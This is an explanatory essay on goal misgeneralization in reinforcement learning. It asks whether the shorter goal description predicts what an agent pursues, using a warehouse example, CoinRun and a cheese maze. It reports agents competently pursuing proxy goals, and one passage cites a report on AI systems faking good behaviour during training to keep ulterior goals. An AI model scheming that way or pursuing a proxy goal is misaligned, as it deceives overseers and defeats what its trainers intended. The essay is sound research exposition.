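# When two goals fit training equally well: whether the shorter goal description predicts what an agent pursues

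## When two goals earn the same reward in training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent is usually a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions.

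Because reward covers only what happens in training, two quite different goals can earn identical reward there and then call for opposite behaviour when the surroundings change. Designers would like to know in advance which goal their agent will pursue. One guess is that it will pursue the simpler goal, meaning the one that takes fewer words or bits to state.

A toy example helps with the definitions. A robot moves around a simulated warehouse, where every level is a new arrangement of shelves on a square grid, with exactly one route between any two squares. One square holds a parcel, and every other square has a painted arrow that points along the route to it. The robot starts on a random square, moves one square at a time, and earns one point for reaching the parcel, less a small discount for each step. The training distribution is the range of levels and how often each one comes up. After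 enough levels, the robot heads straight for the parcel every time.

Someone now repaints the arrows so that they lead to the loading dock, and leaves the parcel where it was. A shift is a change like this between training and test that makes rival goals call for different behaviour. The intended goal, the one the reward was given for, was to reach the parcel. Following the arrows is a proxy goal, which earned just as much reward in training but now leads to the dock. The robot's behavioural goal is whichever goal its behaviour appears to serve after the repainting. The term implies nothing about what goes on inside the robot.

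### Exact and approximate ties

Two goals are in an exact tie when their best policies earn the same training reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a formal and slightly stricter version called goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. They need this definition for a proof about whether training can guarantee honest answers from an AI system.

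The warehouse meets this condition if the arrow goal subtracts one point for every move that departs from an arrow, including standing still. Since only one route leads to the parcel, the best move on each square is then the same under both goals. If the arrow goal instead added a point for every move that follows an arrow, the robot could earn more by wandering off and following the arrows back.

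If some shelves are removed, the robot may have two equally short routes, with arrows marking only one. Following the arrows is still an optimal way to fetch the parcel, but an optimal parcel-fetcher may now ignore them, so the two goals have different sets of optimal policies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a one-sided condition that covers this case. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. This is enough to create the danger, because training on such levels never penalises optimal pursuit of the proxy. But an observer can learn more from the robot's behaviour here than when the two sets match, because a robot that takes the unmarked route half the time is plainly not following arrows, even though its reward is perfect.

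Real training sets usually include some levels that separate the two goals. If the arrows are wrong in one level out of a hundred, the goals are approximately tied, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove how poorly an agent trained under such a tie can perform in deployment. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a robot that follows arrows everywhere loses nothing on the good levels and at most 1 on each bad level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best may stop at this one. If the robot is then deployed where 90% of levels have misleading arrows, and it loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average return falls more than 0.45 short of the best possible.

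The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they characterise a possibility "rather than modeling inductive bias", which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The corresponding lemma in Friedl and colleagues has the same limit. It assumes that the training procedure may output any agent that is optimal in training, and concludes that it may output one with the wrong goal. If training favoured short goals, it would depart from this assumption by not treating all such agents alike.

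### Pursuing the wrong goal well

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiments that made the problem concrete, including one in which an agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of its level ran to the end and generally ignored the coin once the coin had moved. Goal misgeneralization, in their sense, occurs when an agent keeps its capabilities after a shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. (Their formal test asks whether a mixture of goal-seeking agents explains the behaviour better than a mixture of fixed, aimless policies.)

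Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary failure because the agent keeps its capabilities. A robot that drives smoothly to the loading dock after the repainting has misgeneralized its goal. If it jams itself against a shelf instead, it has lost its competence, and we can't tell from its behavior which goal it had.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steers around obstacles as well as before, but it follows the anti-expert and accumulates negative reward,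 even though it can observe that reward. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. To count a failure as goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues leave out. Otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability.

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that must hold for an agent to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They add that these conditions are not sufficient, and that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect proxies to be easier to learn, either because they use features that are simpler or that the network favours, or because they are denser, meaning that they give feedback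 more often. Even on their account, then, simplicity is only one of several possible explanations. The arrow goal, for example, is denser than the parcel goal because it gives feedback on every step rather than only at the end.

### Three things that can be short

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in a fixed language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the standard formal definition, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. This length depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to describe one language in the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They point out that someone could design a language so that a favourite hypothesis is the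 single character "0".

Even with the language fixed, one has to decide what to measure. The first option is the goal alone. The second is the goal together with a planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's word for whatever turns a goal into actions. The third is the policy as the network encodes it, which need not contain a separate goal or planner.

These can conflict, as in the warehouse example. In a made-up language where every word takes 4 bits, "reach parcel" takes 8 bits and "step along arrow" takes 12, so the parcel goal is 4 bits shorter.

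The ranking changes when each description also has to include a planner. To fetch a parcel, the robot has to search for a route among the shelves, and writing down a search procedure might take twenty words, or 80 bits. To follow arrows, it needs only a greedy planner, which takes whichever next move scores best and might take five words, or 20 bits. The totals are 88 bits for the parcel goal and 32 for the arrow goal, so the arrow goal is now shorter, but only because it works with the shorter planner. If both goals used the search procedure, the totals would be 88 and 92, and the parcel goal would still be shorter by 4 bits.

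The ranking can reverse again when the goals are compared by how much the network has to encode. Suppose the arrows come in forty styles, including chevrons and pointing hands, and the shelves are so sparse that heading towards the parcel nearly always works. The language has one 4-bit word, "arrow", for all forty styles. But a network that receives only pixels has to encode something that recognises every style, and that may take more parameters than encoding roughly where the parcel is.

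The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a published measure of this third kind of simplicity. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. The LLC describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings around a solution that perform nearly as well shrinks as the allowed gap in performance narrows. A lower LLC means a simpler solution.

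Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is a reason not to use the first measure by itself. They were studying how to infer people's preferences from behaviour, but the argument applies to any policy. Whatever the robot's policy is, we can define a planner that outputs it regardless of the goal, and pair that planner with a goal that rewards nothing. This pair reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and its goal has almost no length because the planner contains the whole policy. Alternatively, we can define a goal that gives one point for doing exactly what the policy does on each square, and pair it with the greedy planner. Here the length is all in the goal. Both pairs are barely longer than the policy itself, and no pair that reproduces the policy can be much shorter than the policy, so these empty explanations are among the shortest available. Reversing the sign of both goal and planner also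 leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no length, so a robot that seeks parcels brilliantly and a robot that tries to avoid parcels but is perfectly bad at it have about equally short descriptions. Ranking goals by length is therefore meaningful only for a stated planner, or at least a stated class of sensible planners.

### The odds a tie leaves

What should an observer conclude from a tie? Write L for the length of a hypothesis in bits. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−L) before any evidence comes in, which is the chance of producing that particular string of L bits by tossing a fair coin L times. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of hypothesis A against hypothesis B:

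odds = [P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)] × 2^(L_B − L_A)

If A and B explain the training behaviour equally well, the fraction in brackets is 1 and only the second factor remains. A difference of 3 bits then gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, in favour of A. If A and B are the only candidates, A has a probability of 8/9, about 89%.

The bracketed term may not equal 1, even when both goals earn the same reward. Perfect agents would behave alike in that case, but real agents make mistakes, and the mistakes can differ depending on the goal. A robot that searches for routes will go wrong at forks, while one that reads arrows will go wrong where the paint is faint. An observer may therefore be able to tell which goal a robot has from its mistakes during training.

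The formula is also very sensitive to the choice of measure. When we count only the goal's length, the parcel description is 4 bits shorter, which gives odds of 16 to 1 in its favour. When we count the goal and the planner together, the arrows description is 56 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 72 million billion to 1 in favour of the arrows. Neither figure is reliable, since both rest on an invented vocabulary, but they show that the exponent can turn a small disagreement about what to count into a huge difference in the odds.

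These odds are how someone who has already adopted a simplicity prior should divide belief between two accounts of the robot. The derivation doesn't involve gradients, networks or the training algorithm, so a forecast requires a further empirical claim that training arrives at short goals more often than long ones. The strongest version of this claim can be tested by running the same training recipe 90 times and changing only the seed, the random number that fixes the initial parameters and the sampling. With a 3-bit difference, about 80 of the 90 agents should pursue the shorter goal and about 10 the longer.

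### Why training might favour short goals

In *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short LessWrong post, StefanHex and Julian_R (2022) suggest why training might favour simpler goals. They suspect that a simpler goal takes fewer parameters to specify. The remaining parameters can then take any value without changing the behaviour, so more of parameter space implements the simpler goal, and a search through that space is more likely to find it.

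Their picture uses a three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each parameter. A goal that fixes one parameter leaves a surface of solutions, and a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. If the space is a cube with sides of length 1, and any setting within 0.01 of an exact solution counts as good enough, the slab around the surface has a volume of about 0.02 and the cylinder around the line has a volume of about 0.0003. A point chosen at random is about sixty times more likely to land in the slab than in the cylinder.

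Measuring parameter volume in bits connects it to the odds formula. Fixing a parameter to within one eighth of its range takes 3 bits and cuts the available volume to an eighth. If one solution takes 3 more bits to specify than another, it fills an eighth as much volume. A training process that picked solutions in proportion to volume would then produce the other solution eight times as often, so the observer's 8 to 1 odds would also be the actual ratio of training outcomes.

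Two steps in this argument can fail, and StefanHex and Julian_R themselves flag the first, which is that parameters encode policies while the argument is about goals. To connect the two, they expect simple goals to allow simple policies and complex goals to have only complex ones. The many styles of arrow and the search through the shelves show how this expectation can fail, because a two-word goal can require an elaborate policy.

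The second doubtful step is from volume to training. A training run starts somewhere and moves downhill, rather than landing on a point at random. Elliott and colleagues have the most careful version of the volume idea, a formula that trades off the reward a policy forgoes against its LLC. They prove it for an idealised learner that weighs all parameter settings at once, and say that how this learner relates to the gradient-based training people actually use is an open challenge. StefanHex and Julian_R proposed experiments, such as retraining a few hundred perturbed copies of a network and checking how the final solutions spread out, but they had no time to run them and presented the whole idea as a guess.

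A commenter under the post doubted that volume was the right thing to look at and suggested thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics". In chemistry, energetics concerns which product is most stable, and kinetics concerns which one forms fastest. On this view, the order in which an agent learns things matters more than the size of the region it might end up in. In the warehouse, a robot that has learned to read a single arrow already moves in the right direction, whereas half a search procedure may earn nothing, so the robot would learn to follow arrows first. Once arrow-following earned nearly all the reward, the algorithm would have little left to correct, and the robot would never learn the two-word goal it might otherwise have learned later.

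*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, shows how much a prediction can depend on assuming that the path training takes makes no difference. Under that assumption, if training also selects very hard for simple goals, a system clever enough to play along for ulterior reasons should end up with about the simplest long-term goal possible. If that goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", we should expect a hydrogen-maximiser even from training that was all about gold coins. The report's author is sceptical of such predictions, partly because of a more general doubt that the path can be ignored. The example only partly applies to warehouse robots. A goal unrelated to parcels earns a simple robot no reward, so it is not among the goals that fit training equally well. Using simplicity to predict which of those goals the robot will pursue still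 relies on the same assumption about the path.

Brown and Young (2026) provide some evidence on order in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, 12 of them on one target and 96 on two targets in succession, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and where the two targets shared a colour or a shape, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. These results favour the commenter. But a version of their model for predicting preferences that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full one, and they conclude that order explains a relatively small part of the variation.

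The test is also indirect. The commenter meant the order in which things emerge within one run, but Brown and Young varied the order of whole training stages, with one seed per agent. Their other main finding was that shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Word count doesn't explain this, since "reach the cross" and "reach the red one" are about equally long.

### Scoring a case

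The documented experiments can test the prediction directly, provided it is made before looking at the results. For each case, a researcher lists the candidate goals that fit the training levels and the reward, using nothing learned from the test. The researcher then ranks them by length, stating which of the three lengths is used and, if it is the length of the goal alone, assuming the same ordinary planner for every candidate. The prediction is correct if the agent competently pursued the shortest candidate after the shift, and wrong if it competently pursued another. A case can't be scored if the agent lost its competence or mixed the two goals, or if the ranking depends on a choice of wording that reasonable people would make differently.

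With two candidate goals, a random guess is right half the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence that the shorter description predicts what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to show agents pursuing the wrong goal, so always predicting the proxy will do well on them without considering simplicity at all. The informative cases are those where the proxy has the longer description, or where neither goal can be called the intended one.

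The order of the steps matters because a ranking made after seeing what the robot does can hardly fail to favour the goal it pursued. If the robot drives to the loading dock, its goal can be described as "step along arrow" and the alternative as "find the parcel and work out a route to it past the shelves". If it drives to the parcel, its goal can be described as "reach parcel" and the alternative as "at each square look for a painted mark, work out which way it points, and go there". In both cases the observed goal gets the shorter description, and the account sounds reasonable. If somebody tries eight wordings and keeps the one that gives the observed goal a 3-bit lead, specifying which of the eight was chosen takes 3 bits, which cancels the lead. Adding new candidate goals afterwards causes the same problem, because if the robot stops halfway, somebody can always propose that its goal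 was to stop there, which has a very short description.

StefanHex and Julian_R took their examples from published experiments whose outcomes they already knew. That is a fair way to form a hypothesis, but its fit with those examples does not count as a successful prediction.

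## CoinRun: fetching the coin or going right

CoinRun is a video game in the style of Sonic. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to run and jump past saws, lava and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, which also ends the level. Otherwise the level ends when the character dies or after 1,000 time steps. Cobbe and colleagues introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents trained on some levels could cope with levels they had never seen. A program generates every level from a number, so an agent can train on as many different levels as its designers like.

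The coin always lies beside the wall at the right end of the level. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the end of the level therefore take the same route and collect the same reward (10 points in the usual version of the game), so the two goals fit training almost equally well.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues tested which of the two goals an agent pursued. They trained it on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on new levels where the coin was at a random spot the character could reach. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as well as before. The group revised this paper and published it in 2022 as the goal misgeneralization paper.

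This is a case of goal misgeneralization because the agent still dodges obstacles. For comparison, Langosco and colleagues' conference slides include a capability failure in the same game, which the researchers produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

Lack of memory could explain why the agent doesn't go back for a coin it has passed. The network that Koch and colleagues trained chooses each action from the current picture alone. The picture scrolls with the character, so a coin that the character has run past soon drops off the screen. The agent then cannot tell that there is a coin to go back for, whatever its goal is.

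But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory, and their agents also ran to the end and typically ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows an agent that jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

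### How far the agent ignores the coin

Videos of single levels can make the behaviour look more uniform than it is, and Shah and colleagues label their videos as cherry-picked. Success rates give a better picture. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

Anything that travels the length of a level will often bump into the coin, so this result need not mean that the agent partly pursues it. To measure how often an agent would collect the coin by accident, Armstrong and colleagues built a baseline that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent.

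With 50,000 levels, the agent's score has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The trained agent avoids monsters and lava and gets stuck less, so it survives to pass more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole difference. Comparing the agent with their baseline can't confirm this, because the baseline ignores both the coin and the hazards, and either could explain its lower score.

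A cleaner comparison is to hide the coin and change nothing else. The two groups that did this got different results. Koch and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it, even when the coin was never randomly placed in training. This is evidence that seeing the coin has some influence on what the agent does. Shah and colleagues found that their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the agents hit coins only by chance.

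Both groups may be right about their own agents. They used different algorithms, networks and measures. Koch and colleagues counted the levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin, whereas Shah and colleagues averaged the reward. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their agent's score is quite different from the one in the chart Langosco's group published, and that a member of that group confirmed that the baselines differed.

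Shah and colleagues' result is probably better evidence about the recipe in general, because it averages over ten seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each. But an average can obscure differences between agents. The mean reward would hardly change if nine agents ignored the coin completely and one tended slightly to veer towards it. The safest reading is that the coin weakly influences some of these agents and has no influence on others. "Goes right and ignores the coin" is therefore a good description of the behaviour, but it may be incomplete.

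### How little it takes to break the tie

Koch and colleagues also tested how much the coin's position has to vary in training to change the result. They trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of training levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed at random. They counted two kinds of failure: runs where the character died or got stuck, and runs where it reached the end without the coin.

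Runs in which the agent went past the coin became much rarer as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose. When that share was 2%, these runs fell to roughly a third of their original rate. Agents also died or got stuck more often, so only part of the drop came from agents collecting the coin. Still, the 2% share was enough to change what the agents mostly did.

A rough calculation shows how small the difference in reward was. Suppose an agent that just runs right collects a randomly placed coin 59% of the time, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did. If 2% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, the agent misses the coin in 41% of those, or about 0.8% of all training levels. Its loss compared with a coin-fetching agent is even smaller, because some of these failures are deaths that could happen to any agent.

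Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied approximate ties like this one, in which training may stop at the wrong policy. In CoinRun, training mostly didn't stop there. The wrong policy missed only a little reward, but it kept missing it in the same kind of situation, and the training algorithm kept correcting for that.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, instead of how often it was away from the end. When they spread coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. They placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin was presumably a little short of the end in most of these training levels. The two goals led to different places more often than in the 2% experiment, but those places were closer together.

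No training level in this experiment had a coin in the left-hand four-fifths, but what the agents learned carried over to coins in places where they had never seen one. They could have learned to search only the last stretch. Fetching the coin doesn't seem especially hard for this kind of network to learn once running to the end stops working.

Armstrong and colleagues got an agent to seek the coin with no further reward from the game. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which examined unrewarded levels with moved coins and proposed two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A human selected the coin function, using one bit of feedback, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. The agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that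 maximised the average of the two functions.

These experiments suggest that any built-in preference for going right is easy to override. It determines which goal the agent pursues when nothing in the training levels separates the two, but a small amount of separating evidence is enough to change the outcome. The experiments don't show where such a preference comes from.

### The end, the wall and the direction

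The proxy described so far as "reaching the end" could be any of at least three goals. The agent might be trying to reach the end of the level, touch the wall there, or keep moving right. All three lead to the same behaviour on an ordinary level. Moving the coin doesn't separate them either, because the wall stays at the right-hand end of the level.

To distinguish them, Koch and colleagues examined the agent's internals in the 2022 version of their paper. Their agents use an actor-critic method, in which the network takes the current picture and produces two outputs. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor gives a probability for each action. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic estimated. After training, the actor alone determines the behaviour.

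They first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. If the critic had learned to associate reward with the coin, its estimates should have been higher for images with a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

Koch and colleagues also mapped which pixels had the most effect on the critic's output. The wall at the end stood out on these maps at least as much as the coin. This method is less conclusive because the direction of an effect is often hard to interpret. For example, saws sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate. The researchers accept that, based on the maps alone, the coin might still matter somewhat. Together with the 950 images, the maps suggest that the critic mainly responds to the wall.

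The test of the actor used levels where the character could pass through the end wall. An agent trying to touch the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Koch and colleagues' agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the actor kept moving right.

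The candidates make the following predictions:

| Candidate goal | Coin moved to the middle | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin, wherever it is |
| Touch the wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Reach the end | Runs past the coin | Depends on what counts as the end |
| Keep moving right | Runs past the coin | Passes through and continues |
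| What the agent did | Mostly ran past the coin | Passed through and continued |

"Reach the end" is hard to rule out because "the end" can mean two things. If it means where the wall stands, the character achieves the goal on arrival, and the goal doesn't specify what to do next. If it means the furthest point the character can reach, the goal is almost the same as moving right. "Keep moving right" fits the behaviour without having to define the end. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which kept jumping against a solid wall after it could go no further.

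The streak of 114 leaves little doubt about this agent. If it had stopped at the wall in even 2.6% of runs, a streak that long would have had only about a 5% chance. But these appear to be repeated runs of a single trained agent, and many separately trained agents would be needed to estimate how often another seed would produce one that stops at the wall.

### Why the actor and the critic disagree

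In Koch and colleagues' agents, the actor and the critic share most of their network. Both are small networks on top of the same image-processing layers, so they receive the same visual features. The difference between them must come from how each uses those features, and the two serve quite different functions.

The critic has to produce a number that changes over the course of a level. If p is the chance that the character will reach the coin and t is the number of steps it will take, the right estimate is roughly

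V = 10 × p × 0.999^t

where 0.999 is the discount that Koch and colleagues apply for each step. (They also rescale rewards during training, which doesn't affect the argument.) A character that is 200 steps from the coin and has a 95% chance of getting there should receive an estimate of about 7.8. At 20 steps and 99%, the estimate should be about 9.7. To get these numbers right, the critic needs some sign of how close the character is to the end.

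The wall is a good sign of reward because it is large and, in training, always had a coin beside it. Once the wall is in view, also spotting the coin barely improves the critic's estimate. A critic that responded only to the wall would therefore make nearly perfect predictions in training and fail badly once the coin moved.

The actor only needs to pick a good action, which doesn't require knowing how close the end is. On ordinary levels, apart from jumping and waiting for hazards, that action is to go right, both at the start and next to the wall. The level finishes when the character touches the coin, so training never includes a moment when the character has reached the end and should stop. The actor therefore had no chance to learn to stop, and it kept going right when the wall became permeable.

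This explanation goes a little beyond what Koch and colleagues tested. They conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, and say the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They also point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one, because the actor might learn its own shortcut.

The critic arguably has no goal. It predicts reward, and its output isn't used to choose actions after training. Saying that it "favours" the wall means only that its estimates are highest there. Still, the critic is the natural place to look for a representation of the agent's goal, and anyone who had inferred the goal from this critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the permeable wall.

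### A model that seemed to value the coin

Before anyone had moved the coin, a team at OpenAI published *Understanding RL Vision*, a detailed study of a different CoinRun agent. They trained a network for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as long as Koch and colleagues trained theirs, until it failed only about one level in 200. They then grouped the activity in one of its layers into features a person could recognise, such as saws, platforms and enemies, and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

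One of these features responded to coins. The team read the critic's estimate as a chance of success, since the coin is the only reward. In one episode, this estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, as if it were a coin. Someone looking at this evidence could reasonably have concluded that the agent had learned to go for the coin.

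Koch's group later ran the same published model on levels with moved coins, and it behaved just like their own agent. It went right and ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. When they applied OpenAI's tools to these levels, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Several features still included coins, but often together with saws or coloured ground, and none clearly picked out coins wherever they appeared.

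That second analysis has weaknesses. OpenAI's team had trained the model on the original version of CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from a slightly different version, so more than the coin's position had changed. Koch's group also used the new levels to decide which features were important enough to examine, so a coin feature with a weaker effect could have dropped off the list while remaining in the network. The group itself considered the feature results inconclusive.

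The behaviour is easier to interpret than the features. Coins were always next to a wall in training, and the false coin was too, so a feature that responds to any coin would have looked identical to one that responds only to coins beside walls. Even if the critic had learned to recognise coins anywhere, the actor might not have pursued them.

This agent also complicates one possible explanation based on simplicity, which is that recognising a coin takes up too much of the network to be worthwhile. OpenAI's network could already recognise a coin, at least in its usual place beside a wall, and its critic made some use of this, but its actor ran past coins anyway. The network capacity needed for a coin detector therefore can't explain why the actor didn't use one for coins beside a wall, although a detector that worked elsewhere in the level might have needed more.

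### Which description is shorter

In the first version of their paper, Koch and colleagues hypothesised that training favours the policy that runs to the end because it is "simple in terms of its action space", meaning that the agent just moves as far right as possible. They also acknowledged that the coin is a simple feature of what the agent sees. On their account, then, both goals are simple in some respect, and the agent learned the one with the simpler rule for action.

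Others have since stated the idea without this qualification. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes the CoinRun agents as learning "a simpler side-goal", and Armstrong and colleagues introduce the problem by writing that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its data. Neither statement includes a measure of simplicity, and both describe a result that was already known.

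The result here depends on the measure. If we count only the length of the goal, "get coin", "touch wall", "reach end" and "move right" each take 8 bits, because each has two words and every word takes 4 bits in the made-up language from earlier. The odds between any two are even. We could lengthen "coin" by spelling out what a coin looks like, or "end" by spelling out what counts as the end of a level, but reasonable people would disagree about which to spell out. By the rules set out earlier, CoinRun can't be scored on this measure.

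The simplicity prediction looks impressive if we describe the intended goal as "get the coin and reach the end" and compare it with "reach the end". In the 4-bit language, the first description takes 20 bits and the second takes 8, which gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of going to the end. The agent did go to the end.

But the comparison would give the same result whatever the agent did, because adding a condition to a goal always makes its description longer. We could equally show that "get the coin" is shorter than "get the coin and reach the end", and so predict that the agent would fetch the coin. The reward also depended only on collecting the coin, which happened to be at the end. An agent that collected a coin in the middle of a level would have earned the full 10 points without going any further.

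The comparison becomes more informative when each description includes a planner. An agent that fetches coins and an agent that runs right both have to jump over saws and avoid enemies. Describing those skills takes the same number of bits for each, so the descriptions differ in length only in how the agent decides where to go. An agent that moves right needs one fixed direction.

An agent that fetches the coin needs more than that, because it usually can't see the coin from where it starts. It has to travel until the coin appears, then work out where it is relative to the character and steer towards it. On ordinary levels the efficient way to find the coin is to go right, so the shortest coin-fetching rule is something like "move right until a coin appears, then go to it". This rule includes all of the go-right rule and adds a second part. The agent needs that second part to fetch moved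 coins, unlike the extra condition in "get the coin and reach the end".

On this measure, moving right has the shorter description, and the actor went right, as predicted. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on a particular choice of words. But the people who produced it already knew what the actor had done, and always predicting that it would pursue the proxy would have worked just as well.

None of these experiments estimated the third measure, the complexity of the policy as the network encodes it. StefanHex and Julian_R's parameter-space argument would favour moving right if steering towards coins takes extra parameters, which seems likely but is still a guess.

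The two rival explanations from earlier, how often a goal gives feedback and how early the agent learns it, could also account for the result. Moving right improves the agent's chances of reward throughout the level, while the coin is out of view most of the time. Early in training, an agent that happens to go right more often will also reach more coins, so it can form the habit before it learns what a coin is.

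If so, the length of the rule may matter only because short rules tend to be quick to learn. Telling the explanations apart would require levels where the shorter rule is slower to learn. The CoinRun experiments vary where the coin is and how often it moves, but in all of them, moving in a single direction works nearly everywhere.

The disagreement between the actor and the critic is a more direct problem for the idea that agents pursue the goal with the shortest description. "Touch wall" and "move right" are equally short, yet the critic followed the first and the actor the second, after the same training and with the same visual features. Simplicity may well have helped shape both, but relative to the job each had to do. The actor needs only a direction to choose actions, while the critic needs a marker of progress to estimate reward. A forecast of such an agent's behavior would have to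 start from the actor's job, because the actor determines what the agent does.

CoinRun supports the claim that an agent can learn a short rule for action over the alternatives when nothing in training counts against it. It gives much weaker support to the claim that agents learn the shorter goal, since the goals themselves are about equally short. Shah and colleagues state that their framework doesn't predict which of the available goals training will produce, and Brown and Young wrote in 2026 that a principled understanding of such generalisation was still lacking. Koch and colleagues extended their hypothesis about simple actions to an agent that runs to the corner of a maze, where no single direction leads to the goal.

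## Maze with the cheese fixed in the corner: cheese or corner

In the maze experiment, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. The game comes from Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels that also includes the usual version of CoinRun. The cheese normally lies on a random square, but Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they then tested it with the cheese on random squares, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

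Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later examined networks from this experiment and described the game in more detail. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the level. At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze. The cheese is therefore always in view, so a lack of memory can't explain this result, though it could explain why a CoinRun agent doesn't go back for a coin.

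The result seems solid. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several seeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game from scratch and trained agents with eight seeds. When every training level had the cheese in the top-left corner, their agents also went to that corner in test levels where the cheese was elsewhere.

### Why the tie is exact

The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off from its neighbours. The algorithm goes through the walls in random order and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares.

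From any square, then, only one move leads towards the corner. In training the cheese is on the corner square, so the same move leads towards the cheese. If the corner goal gives a reward once, on arrival, the two goals have the same optimal policies on every training level, which meets Friedl and colleagues' strict definition of ambiguity.

The mouse's mistakes, unlike the warehouse robot's, would not help an observer much in working out its goal. Both goals require searching for the same square, so a mouse with a poor sense of direction would take the same wrong turns whichever goal it had.

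### A place or an object

Suppose each description includes the same general route-finder, a procedure that takes a maze and a target square and returns the next move. The two descriptions can then differ in length only in the part that states the target. The corner is a place and the cheese is an object, and which takes less text to state depends on the language the descriptions are written in.

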